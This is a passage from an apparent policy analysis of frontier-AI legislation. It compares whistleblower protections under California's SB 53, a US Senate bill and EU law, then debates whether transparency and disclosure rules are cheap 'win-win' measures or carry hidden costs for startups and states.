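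The law gives employees more protection than the $10,000 penalty alone would. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher two weeks after she contacts the attorney general, and says it was cutting costs. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a court order to protect her while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

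SB 53 also bars developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from giving these warnings or reporting other violations under section 1102.5. An early draft banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy", which might have left individual nondisclosure agreements in place. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

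Other late changes weakened the protections. The early draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the September amendments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Frontier developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). These contractors may be the first to see a dangerous result, but SB 53 protects them only if they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

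The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed any special rule for AI. They argued that existing law already covered AI and made clear who qualified for protection by tying it to illegal acts. They also argued that people would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently, because researchers disagree about what counts as a risk. The phrase does call for judgment, but under the rule they preferred, the state's general law would not protect a tester who found that a model could help kill thousands of people if the danger involved no illegal act.

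### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whether or not it trains frontier models. The protection would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths or involve a listed type of weapon.

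It would also let workers report a security lapse that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI. An employee who noticed that a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's weights could report it before any theft or injury occurred. The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to investigate. As in California, the press is not among them.

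A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under rules taken from an airline whistleblower law. If the secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. A worker who won would get their job back with full seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Workers could not sign these rights away or agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration.

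The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and in August 2026 supporters were still looking for a way to bring it to a vote. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment will take effect only if the final act includes it, and the defense bill was still before Congress on December 8, 2026, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

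The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on June 4, 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues praise it more cautiously than they praise Grassley's bill. The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

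In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. The sponsors' summary describes model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one representative was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill.

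### Protection in the European Union

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 those fields have included the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and trainees, and also relatives who could face retaliation at their own jobs. Workers can report to an authority without telling their employer first. They can also go public if, for example, the authority fails to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. Revealing a trade secret is lawful if the person reasonably believed it was necessary to expose the breach. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract.

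Like California's general law, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, not reports of danger alone. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious risks to public safety. A company that ignores such a danger may be breaking the law, so an employee who reports the danger may also be reporting a breach.

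### The explosives tester under each law

Suppose the tester is on the staff of a large frontier developer and reports the explosives problem to a permitted government recipient.

| Law | Status | Does it protect the tester? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | In force | Probably not | The tester needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law |
| SB 53 | In force | No | The listed weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
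| Illinois general law | In force | Yes, if employed in Illinois | It covers a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| New York general law | In force | Yes, if employed in New York | It covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate bill | It would | The company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
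| 2026 defense-bill amendment | Proposed | It would | Its protections are nearly identical to those in the Senate bill |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Not now | A draft gives workers no rights |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Perhaps, if employed in the EU | The tester needs reasonable grounds to believe that the release breached the AI Act |

SB 53 does not protect the tester, even though the tester is almost certainly a covered employee and even if an attack could kill 500 people. The Act's other kinds of catastrophic risk don't cover this danger either. A human terrorist would direct the attack, so the model would not be committing a crime without human oversight, and a model that answers a jailbroken prompt has not escaped anyone's control.

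Small changes to the facts can reverse the result in California. If the model helped with nerve gas instead of explosives, and the tester could reasonably foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one attack, SB 53 would apply. If the company's published framework promised to withhold any model that gave effective help with explosives, releasing the model would arguably violate the duty to comply with the framework, and any employee could report it under section 1102.5. A false public statement by the company about the explosives tests would help the tester less, because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and this risk does not meet the definition. The tester would have to find another law that the statement violated.

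If the tester were a contractor in California, neither state law would protect them even in the nerve gas case, but the Senate bill would. No US law in the table would clearly protect a tester who gave the results to a newspaper.

Even the Senate bill might leave employees exposed to trade-secret claims. It classifies a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation", but a court would have to decide whether that counts as a "suspected violation of law" under the 2016 trade-secret immunity. SB 53 leaves a similar question open for covered employees. A company could not fire one for giving the attorney general confidential evidence of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but it might still try to sue, because SB 53's new section has no trade-secret exception. The employee could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation.

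### Choices for lawmakers

The easiest choice is to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and outside testers. The Institute for Law & AI thought SB 53's early draft was close to ideal on this point. The case for covering them is getting stronger, because auditors in Illinois will soon see documents the public can't read.

Lawmakers disagree more about which dangers to cover. Employees may find the numbers in California's SB 53 harder to apply than the Senate bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger", even though the numbers look clearer. A tester can often tell that a model gives dangerous help, but may have no sensible way to estimate whether the resulting attack would injure 40 people or 60. The Senate bill's phrase has been part of federal law for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. It would probably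 attract more weak claims than SB 53's threshold does, but employees would not have to forecast casualties before they could safely report a danger.

Some of the drawbacks of broader coverage depend on who receives the reports. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office with procedures for handling AI disclosures. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and whistleblowers could expect to reach someone able to assess their findings. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if companies worry about trade secrets, a law could protect reports of dangers that break no law only when they go to such an office. California's attorney general runs a hotline, but SB 53 does not require it to keep reports confidential. The Senate bill allows reports to any member of Congress, which gives workers more choice but makes secrets harder to protect.

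Lawmakers can void agreements that silence whistleblowers, as the Senate bill would, or forbid companies from making them, as SB 53 does. The Institute for Law & AI considers voiding them less controversial. But a void clause can still frighten an employee who doesn't know it is void, so an enforced ban works better. The SEC, for example, brings cases against companies whose agreements lack an exception for reports to the agency.

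Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill pays whistleblowers a reward. Luskin would also like the Senate bill to cover companies that break their internal safety rules, which would let more people come forward but not pay them for the risk. In securities cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. That model would be hard to copy under SB 53 because its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. Even 30 percent of the maximum fine would be $300,000, compared with the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. If the danger was legal, there would be no fine to share, so lawmakers who wanted to reward the explosives tester would need another source of money.

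## The case that these policies cost almost nothing

Winter and Bullock make the fullest argument that governments can make AI safer without slowing it down. The "optionality" in *Radical Optionality* is a government's freedom to choose among several workable responses once it learns what advanced AI can do. Their argument for preserving that freedom starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
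2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The last two assumptions imply that governments should start preparing now, and the second implies that they shouldn't write detailed rules yet. Winter and Bullock point to Congress's attempt to regulate home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. SB 1047, with its $100 million threshold for training costs, might have aged just as badly. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final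 training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Some preparations would help however the technology turned out, and gathering information is among the most useful. An agency that already receives reports on frontier models will make better decisions in an emergency and will have practice keeping company secrets safe. Winter and Bullock want companies to publish what they can without helping competitors, and to report more sensitive details confidentially to a government office. They would have the federal government handle the confidential reports, because most states can't store or analyze them securely.

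As evidence that such reports are a light burden, they cite a rule that the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send the bureau one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. But the estimate leaves out the work of running the safety tests and writing up the results, so it is fair only for a company that would do that work anyway.

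Winter and Bullock also say that whistleblower protections impose "virtually no positive obligations" on companies. That is true of a ban on retaliation but less true of SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, which a company has to staff.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also argues that AI companies are still inside the Pareto frontier, because the technology and its norms are immature. They should therefore be able to disclose more "at minimal, if any, cost" to other aims such as privacy, security and innovation. The report proposes relying on developers' expertise but having outsiders check their claims.

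The report attaches a condition to each aim. To protect trade secrets, companies should publish only what their competitors already know and give sensitive commercial information to the government. To protect security, they should describe risks in general terms and, before publishing a specific flaw, warn those who can fix it. To protect innovation, the government should ask mainly for information that companies already produce for their own use.

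The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of how little companies disclose. The index scored 14 major developers, which averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about how people use their models. These scores show that companies could disclose much more, but not that doing so would cost them nothing. A company may keep quiet out of habit, or because it has worked out that silence benefits it. The report says its writers "strongly believe" that the industry is short of the Pareto frontier, but it doesn't measure what disclosure would cost.

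Its more concrete comparison is with seat belts, which have saved over 8,900 American lives a year without making cars unaffordable or worse at carrying people. Still, not everyone saw seat belts as a Pareto improvement. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

### Writing existing practice into law

A law costs little if it requires what companies already do. Before SB 53 existed, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as turning those promises into law. Anthropic (2025) made the same point when it endorsed SB 53, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom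 Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that other large companies could follow these practices because Anthropic had done so while making a profit and growing fast.

Anthropic has a stake in this, because a rule that matches its own practices costs it less than it costs a rival with different ones. Also, if every company already did what the law requires and would have kept doing it, the law would cost almost nothing but would add almost no safety. The safety gain has to come from companies that would otherwise do less, and they bear most of the cost.

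Suppose a reporting law applies to five developers, and four of them already spend $1 million a year on the reports it requires. The law costs the fifth developer $1 million a year, while the other four lose only the freedom to stop reporting. That $1 million is small for an industry with billions in revenue, but the fifth developer is still worse off unless it gets something in return.

### Stopping rivals from undercutting careful companies

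A developer might get an assurance about its rivals. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run a safety test that costs $20 million. Each test reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $15 million to each developer. But if only one runs the test, the other will launch first and take $50 million of business from it.

| | B tests | B skips |
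|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gains $10 million, B gains $10 million | A loses $55 million, B gains $65 million |
| **A skips** | A gains $65 million, B loses $55 million | Neither gains or loses |

Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. So both skip it, and both miss out on $10 million. An enforced rule requiring both to test would leave both companies and the public better off.

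Brundage thinks the industry is already in something like this position. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, he writes that "cutthroat competition is leading to corner-cutting", and that companies routinely release models with known problems because they feel they have no time to fix them. Anthropic also warned that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

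A formal model in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) shows that a penalty can help even the companies subject to it. In the model, the developer of a general-purpose AI system bargains with a specialist company that adapts the system. For some parameter values, the threat of a fine makes the developer keep its system more open, the final product performs better, and both companies earn more than they would without the rule. The result is about openness rather than safety, and it shows only that such gains are possible.

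The benefit to companies also depends on how much they fear an accident. If each test in the example were worth only $5 million to each company, a rule that required both tests would cost each company $10 million. A developer that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will see the rule as only an expense.

SB 53 is also weaker than the rule in the example, because it doesn't make anyone run a particular test. Anthropic claims only that the law creates a level playing field on disclosure. The California Report predicts that disclosure combined with independent verification will lead to a "race to the top", in which companies adopt safer practices because outsiders can see who is cutting corners. California's law requires the disclosure but not the verification.

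### Learning before regulating

Information gathered now could make later rules better and more precise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the lack of evidence about AI risks is a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence. It lists 15 aims for such rules, including internal risk assessments and incident reports.

A simple example shows how much such evidence can be worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of model will do $50 billion of damage, and a strict rule costing $10 billion would prevent it. A government that can't tell whether the model is dangerous should not impose the rule, because the expected damage is only $5 billion. A government that could find out for certain would impose the rule only if the model was dangerous, at an expected cost of $1 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $4 billion. If company reports revealed the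 danger only one time in four, and never raised a false alarm, they would be worth $1 billion, far more than a few companies would spend on writing them.

In this example the information also helps industry, because companies avoid the expense of complying with a strict rule on a harmless model. But the information is useless if the government can't act on it, which is why Winter and Bullock emphasize hiring experts so strongly. It could also do harm if officials misread the reports and regulated a harmless model. Winter and Bullock admit that regulators with the power to act might see dangers that don't exist, and they rely on elected officials to supervise the regulators.

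The California Report adds that delay can make problems much harder to fix. Researchers warned about computer security in the 1970s, while the internet was still a small government project. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its builders had largely locked in its weaknesses.

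### Sparing the industry a backlash

A serious accident could lead to harsh rules for every developer, including the careful ones. Bullock (2026) suggests that if rapid progress causes a surge in public demand for regulation, companies might prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way. Clumsy rules can do great damage. *Radical Optionality* estimates that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels.

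Lawsuits are another form of backlash. The California Report describes how tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking and then, in 1998, agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Without accusing AI companies of the same motives, the report argues that published and independently checked safety practices would help a careful developer defend itself in court. It also says that developers with "suspect safety practices" would be the most exposed, so part of the benefit to careful developers would come at the expense of careless ones.

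Disclosure can also provoke a backlash, since an incident report may give the public its first reason to demand strict rules. A company that expected the incident to stay secret would have been better off without the law, at least for a while.

### Other candidates

Supporters have proposed several more measures of this kind, including a legal safe harbor for outside researchers who test models in good faith. The terms of service of many AI products forbid such tests, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. A safe harbor would cost developers little if researchers had to report flaws to them before publishing, but developers would still have to tell honest testers from attackers.

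Antitrust guidance might cost even less. Competing companies may hesitate to discuss safety with each other because a court might treat the discussion as collusion. Winter and Bullock want the government to make clear that developers may share specific kinds of safety information through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The guidance would have to be specific, or companies could use safety talks as cover for agreements that hurt their customers.

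Upadhyay and colleagues would require developers to release miniature "analog" models, but their proposal is also meant to speed up innovation. Developers would have one to three months after launching a frontier model to publish its miniature under an open-source license. Startups and universities could then study and build on technology they could not afford to develop themselves. Some of what they learned might help them compete with the company that paid for the miniature.

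Several of these policies have support from people who disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues, who think superintelligence may arrive within a decade, write jointly with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Both sides support transparency, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and safe harbors for researchers. Their agreement suggests that the case for these policies doesn't depend on one forecast of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about cost, since none of them would have to pay for compliance.

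### Audits, state laws and public money

Winter and Bullock qualify the claim of negligible cost. They concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as disclosure, although they think the burden would still be fairly small if auditors protected trade secrets. Audits, or something like them, are the "verify" in the "trust but verify" principle of California's own experts, and the state has so far adopted only the less burdensome "trust" half. Extending whistleblower protection to contractors, another popular improvement, might also require companies to set up more reporting channels, according to the California Report.

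They also say that state transparency laws work well only if the states harmonize them. In April 2026 they called the danger of a burdensome patchwork "almost purely hypothetical". Illinois added its own law three months later. A company can probably write one framework for California, New York and Illinois, but it will have to track their different rules on audits and incident reports. Congress could replace the state rules with a single standard. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft Great American AI Act has a transparency framework similar to California's and New York's.

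Finally, they accept that taxpayers would pay, since reading incident reports can be expensive even when writing them is cheap. The California Report notes that the federal cybersecurity agency expects its mandatory reporting program to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though that program covers far more organizations than the few that build frontier models.

### Does a 5 percent chance of success justify almost any spending?

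Winter and Bullock write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting the money spent on it, a 5 percent chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over.

The probability of a benefit can't show on its own that a measure justifies its cost, because the size of the benefit matters just as much. If a measure costs *C* and has a 5 percent chance of producing a benefit *B*, its expected net benefit is 0.05 × *B* − *C*. It breaks even if *B* is 20 times the cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, *B* must be 20,000 times the cost.

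Transformer reports that the Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year. If the office had a 5 percent chance of success, success would have to produce $2 billion of benefit to cover one year's budget, and $2 trillion to repay it a thousand times over, as Winter and Bullock describe. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. At that value, success would have to save 200 lives to break even, or 200,000 for the thousandfold return.

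If a disaster would kill 200 million people, cutting its probability by one in a million saves 200 lives on average. Anyone who accepts the essay's first assumption can easily believe that a competent government office might do that. Saving 200,000 would take a cut of one in a thousand, which is a lot to expect from one office in one year. The spending looks like a good bet, but the thousandfold return is an exaggeration.

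The spending that can be justified has a limit, so "almost unlimited" is also too strong. By the same paper's calculation, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades, depending on how well the spending works. If the spending had only a 5 percent chance of removing the risk, the justified amount would fall to 0.25 percent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $75 billion a year, or 750 times the proposed budget.

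The calculation also assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. A leaked report could help a criminal, and a new agency could abuse its powers, so the calculation should subtract the risk of harm. Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid counterproductive measures. The calculation doesn't compare a measure with other uses of the same resources, either. Political capital is especially scarce, since Winter and Bullock report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

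A supporter of much stricter regulation could use the same argument. If a small chance of preventing catastrophe is worth almost any amount of public money, it might also be worth a long delay in AI progress. Winter and Bullock reply that delay is also dangerous, because powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their case for spending money but not delaying progress therefore depends on a judgment that AI's benefits could be as large as its risks.

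### Pareto improvements or good bargains?

Public spending on AI expertise can easily pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but it fails the Pareto test because some of the taxpayers who fund it are sure that transformative AI is hype. The disclosure rules and the ban on retaliation better fit the looser label "win-win", as long as legislators write them well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that good regulation can deliver both safety and innovation, but grants that bad regulation creates "harmful drag". Still, if SB 53 had clearly made every large developer better off, OpenAI and Meta would have had little reason to lobby against it. They may have feared later rules more than this one, or had less to gain than Anthropic because the law resembled Anthropic's existing practice.

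Antitrust guidance probably comes closest to the strict standard. It would cost the government little, and a developer that saw no value in safety talks could skip them.

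## The case that they cost more than they appear to

Critics who put innovation first think supporters of these laws count the wrong costs. These critics worry more about startups that never launch and stricter laws that may follow the mild ones than about the hours OpenAI's staff spend writing a safety framework.

Their guiding principle is "permissionless innovation", which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. The article credits this approach with helping the internet grow, because new services rarely needed advance approval and so cost little to start. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat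 Trump's AI Policy Vision*, add that every state already has consumer-protection and civil-rights laws that apply to AI.

Those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, which is little help if an AI-assisted pandemic has killed thousands of people. SB 53 also lets companies release models without anyone's permission, so it departs from Thierer's principle much less than SB 1047 would have.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a post for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that safety paperwork could even make AI less safe. A small company that must assess the risk of catastrophe has less time to fix everyday faults that may affect more people. It must also document a product's risks but not its benefits, which might discourage it from releasing something useful. And a malicious developer could follow every procedure and still sell a harmful product. Under SB 53,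 though, that developer would have to admit to any catastrophic risk it knew about or break the law by lying. Most of the paperwork also falls on large developers, which can afford to work on both catastrophic risks and everyday faults.

### Fifty sets of rules

President Trump has objected to state AI laws mainly because there are so many of them. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A month later he signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones" (Washington Legal Foundation blog, 2026). R Street's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* counts more than 1,200 AI-related proposals in 2025, over 180 of which passed. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the problem to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine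 in medieval Germany.

The extra cost comes from small differences between laws. If complying with one law takes $300,000 of legal and administrative work, ten identical laws cost a developer little more than $300,000, because one set of documents satisfies them all. Ten laws with different definitions and deadlines could cost up to $3 million. Much of that is a fixed cost, about the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 50,000.

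Hiring more lawyers can't resolve every difference between state rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could keep separate pigs for the California market. An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that frontier developers have no such option, since training a second model for one state is a billion-dollar undertaking. A state rule that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model for users everywhere.

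But SB 53 requires companies to produce documents, not to change how they train their models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The critics still have a point about details, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, finds agreement on the broad outline but disagreement about definitions and scope.

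Another objection is constitutional. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Perault and Ramaswamy thought the RAISE bill might fail this test, since it would have made companies in Seattle or Austin publish information about work done entirely outside New York. They also argued that AI developers have fewer ways than pork farmers to recover the cost of a state's rules or avoid them. Many AI products are free, so their developers have no price to raise, and an open-source developer can't stop New Yorkers from using its model.

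In the pork case, however, the Court refused to treat compliance costs alone as an impermissible burden, at least where producers could pass some of them on. A law that mainly requires a few documents also needs less justification than one that changes a product. *The Evidence Gap*, another piece from Andreessen Horowitz, calls the test for excessive burdens the hardest part of the analysis.

The Trump administration has since changed its position somewhat. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. He sees a remarkable shift after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

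### Staying under the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with companies holding back to stay below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. If the full duties cost $3 million a year, a company with $499 million in revenue would end up at least $1 million worse off by signing a new $2 million contract. A $50 million contract would still be worth signing if it earned more than $3 million in profit, so the threshold should affect only companies very close to it. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and the ones it names, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, are far from the threshold.

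The computing threshold will also become outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer 16 months from now could match today's 10^26-operation model with half the computing, and the law would not cover the new model. Lowering the threshold could bring in relatively benign models, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden them.

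### Rewarding vague promises

People who want stronger rules also worry that fining companies for broken promises encourages vague ones. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says a company could lawfully announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

Critics who prioritize innovation conclude that such laws produce paperwork instead of safety. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute says in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that New York's RAISE Act puts "checking boxes over achieving actual beneficial outcomes". The Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine, objects that large developers in California must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

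But a vague framework has drawbacks for the company. Customers and journalists can compare it with a competitor's, and SB 53 bars the company from misleading the public about how well it manages catastrophic risk. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice has to write a detailed framework anyway.

### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. A report might show rivals which tests a developer considers worth running, or show attackers where its safeguards are weak. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that federal officials should handle catastrophic risks such as biological weapons because they have more information and the right security clearances.

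SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive details, although the public would learn less from heavily redacted documents. The confidential reports to California's emergency office are a bigger worry, because a hacker who broke into the office's files could read reports from several companies at once. Even if equivalent federal rules replaced California's incident reports, companies would still have to send the office their quarterly summaries.

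### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Perault and Ramaswamy are most concerned about startups and entrepreneurs, which they call "Little Tech". a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that a startup may have to pull engineers off its product to comply with a new state law. Frazier and Thierer estimate that an average startup pays at least $6,000 in legal fees for a simple change to its privacy policy.

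A large company can also use income from its other businesses to keep its AI prices steady. A startup must then absorb its compliance costs or charge more than its rival. If enough startups give up, the law protects the big companies it was meant to restrain. Reason (2025) says people who hope regulation will rein in Big Tech should consider why Anthropic is calling for it.

SB 53 spares startups most of this burden through its revenue threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy were criticizing an earlier version of New York's bill, which based its threshold on training costs and could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. The final law uses California's revenue threshold. OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against SB 53, which is odd if it protects incumbents.

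Companies that the law exempts could still face some costs. Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, and says some venture capitalists fear this will raise costs for the startups they fund.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that comparable disclosure laws for social media violated the First Amendment. Another Andreessen Horowitz proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, says that a disclosure rule may be unconstitutional if the information is controversial, not factual, or unduly burdensome to provide.

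A safety framework is open to this objection because it contains judgments as well as facts. A company whose managers think AI catastrophe is science fiction must still publish how it decides when a model could cause one. But SB 53 doesn't dictate their conclusion, and they can use the framework to explain why they consider the risk tiny.

The roadmap also accepts some compulsory disclosure. It suggests that developers of powerful models publish a short list of "AI model facts":

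- who built the model;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and the types of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

Apart from the period of the training data, this is close to what SB 53 requires of smaller frontier developers when they release a model. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about the frameworks and risk assessments that the law requires of large developers.

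### The first law makes the next one easier

*AI Policy Contagion* also raises the fear that Stiglitz described, that a mild change will lead to worse ones, and compares the spread of state AI laws to a disease. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination, and its legislators then spent two years trying to scale it back and delay it. Several other states, including Texas and South Carolina, pushed similar bills anyway. Legislators elsewhere can copy a first law before anyone knows how well it works. Legislators at home can also build on it, since adding an audit requirement to an existing law is easier than writing a new one.

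Heavier regulation could follow whether transparency rules succeed or fail. If safety reports turn into routine filings, the Reason Foundation warns, legislators may decide that transparency doesn't work and turn to stricter measures. Day, who runs a startup advocacy group called the American Innovators Network, also argues in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* that states often complicate and delay national solutions when they move first.

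Copying can also make a law milder, as it did when New York adopted most of California's text. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if such state laws fail, the result will probably be worse law or no law. Illinois decided to add audits, which supports the critics.

### What would count as evidence

Courts will have to settle the constitutional objections. The other arguments lead to predictions that researchers can check, at least roughly, given how few companies and states are involved.

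| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many state laws multiply fixed costs | Compliance spending jumps with each new state law | Developers use one set of documents for every state |
| Thresholds make companies hold back | Companies cluster just below 10^26 operations or $500 million | Companies pass both lines without slowing down |
| Binding promises become vague | Frameworks lose specific commitments after a law takes effect | Frameworks keep their commitments or add more |
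| Disclosure exposes secrets | Someone traces a copied method or an attack to a report | Years of reports cause no such leak |
| Incumbents gain from the rules | Fewer startups enter or raise money than would have without the law | Startups enter and raise money at the same rate |
| Modest laws lead to stricter ones | States with disclosure laws add tougher rules sooner than similar states | Modest laws take the place of tougher bills |

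Even good data couldn't settle how much AI progress is worth giving up to make a catastrophe less likely.

### Critics who accept a narrow law

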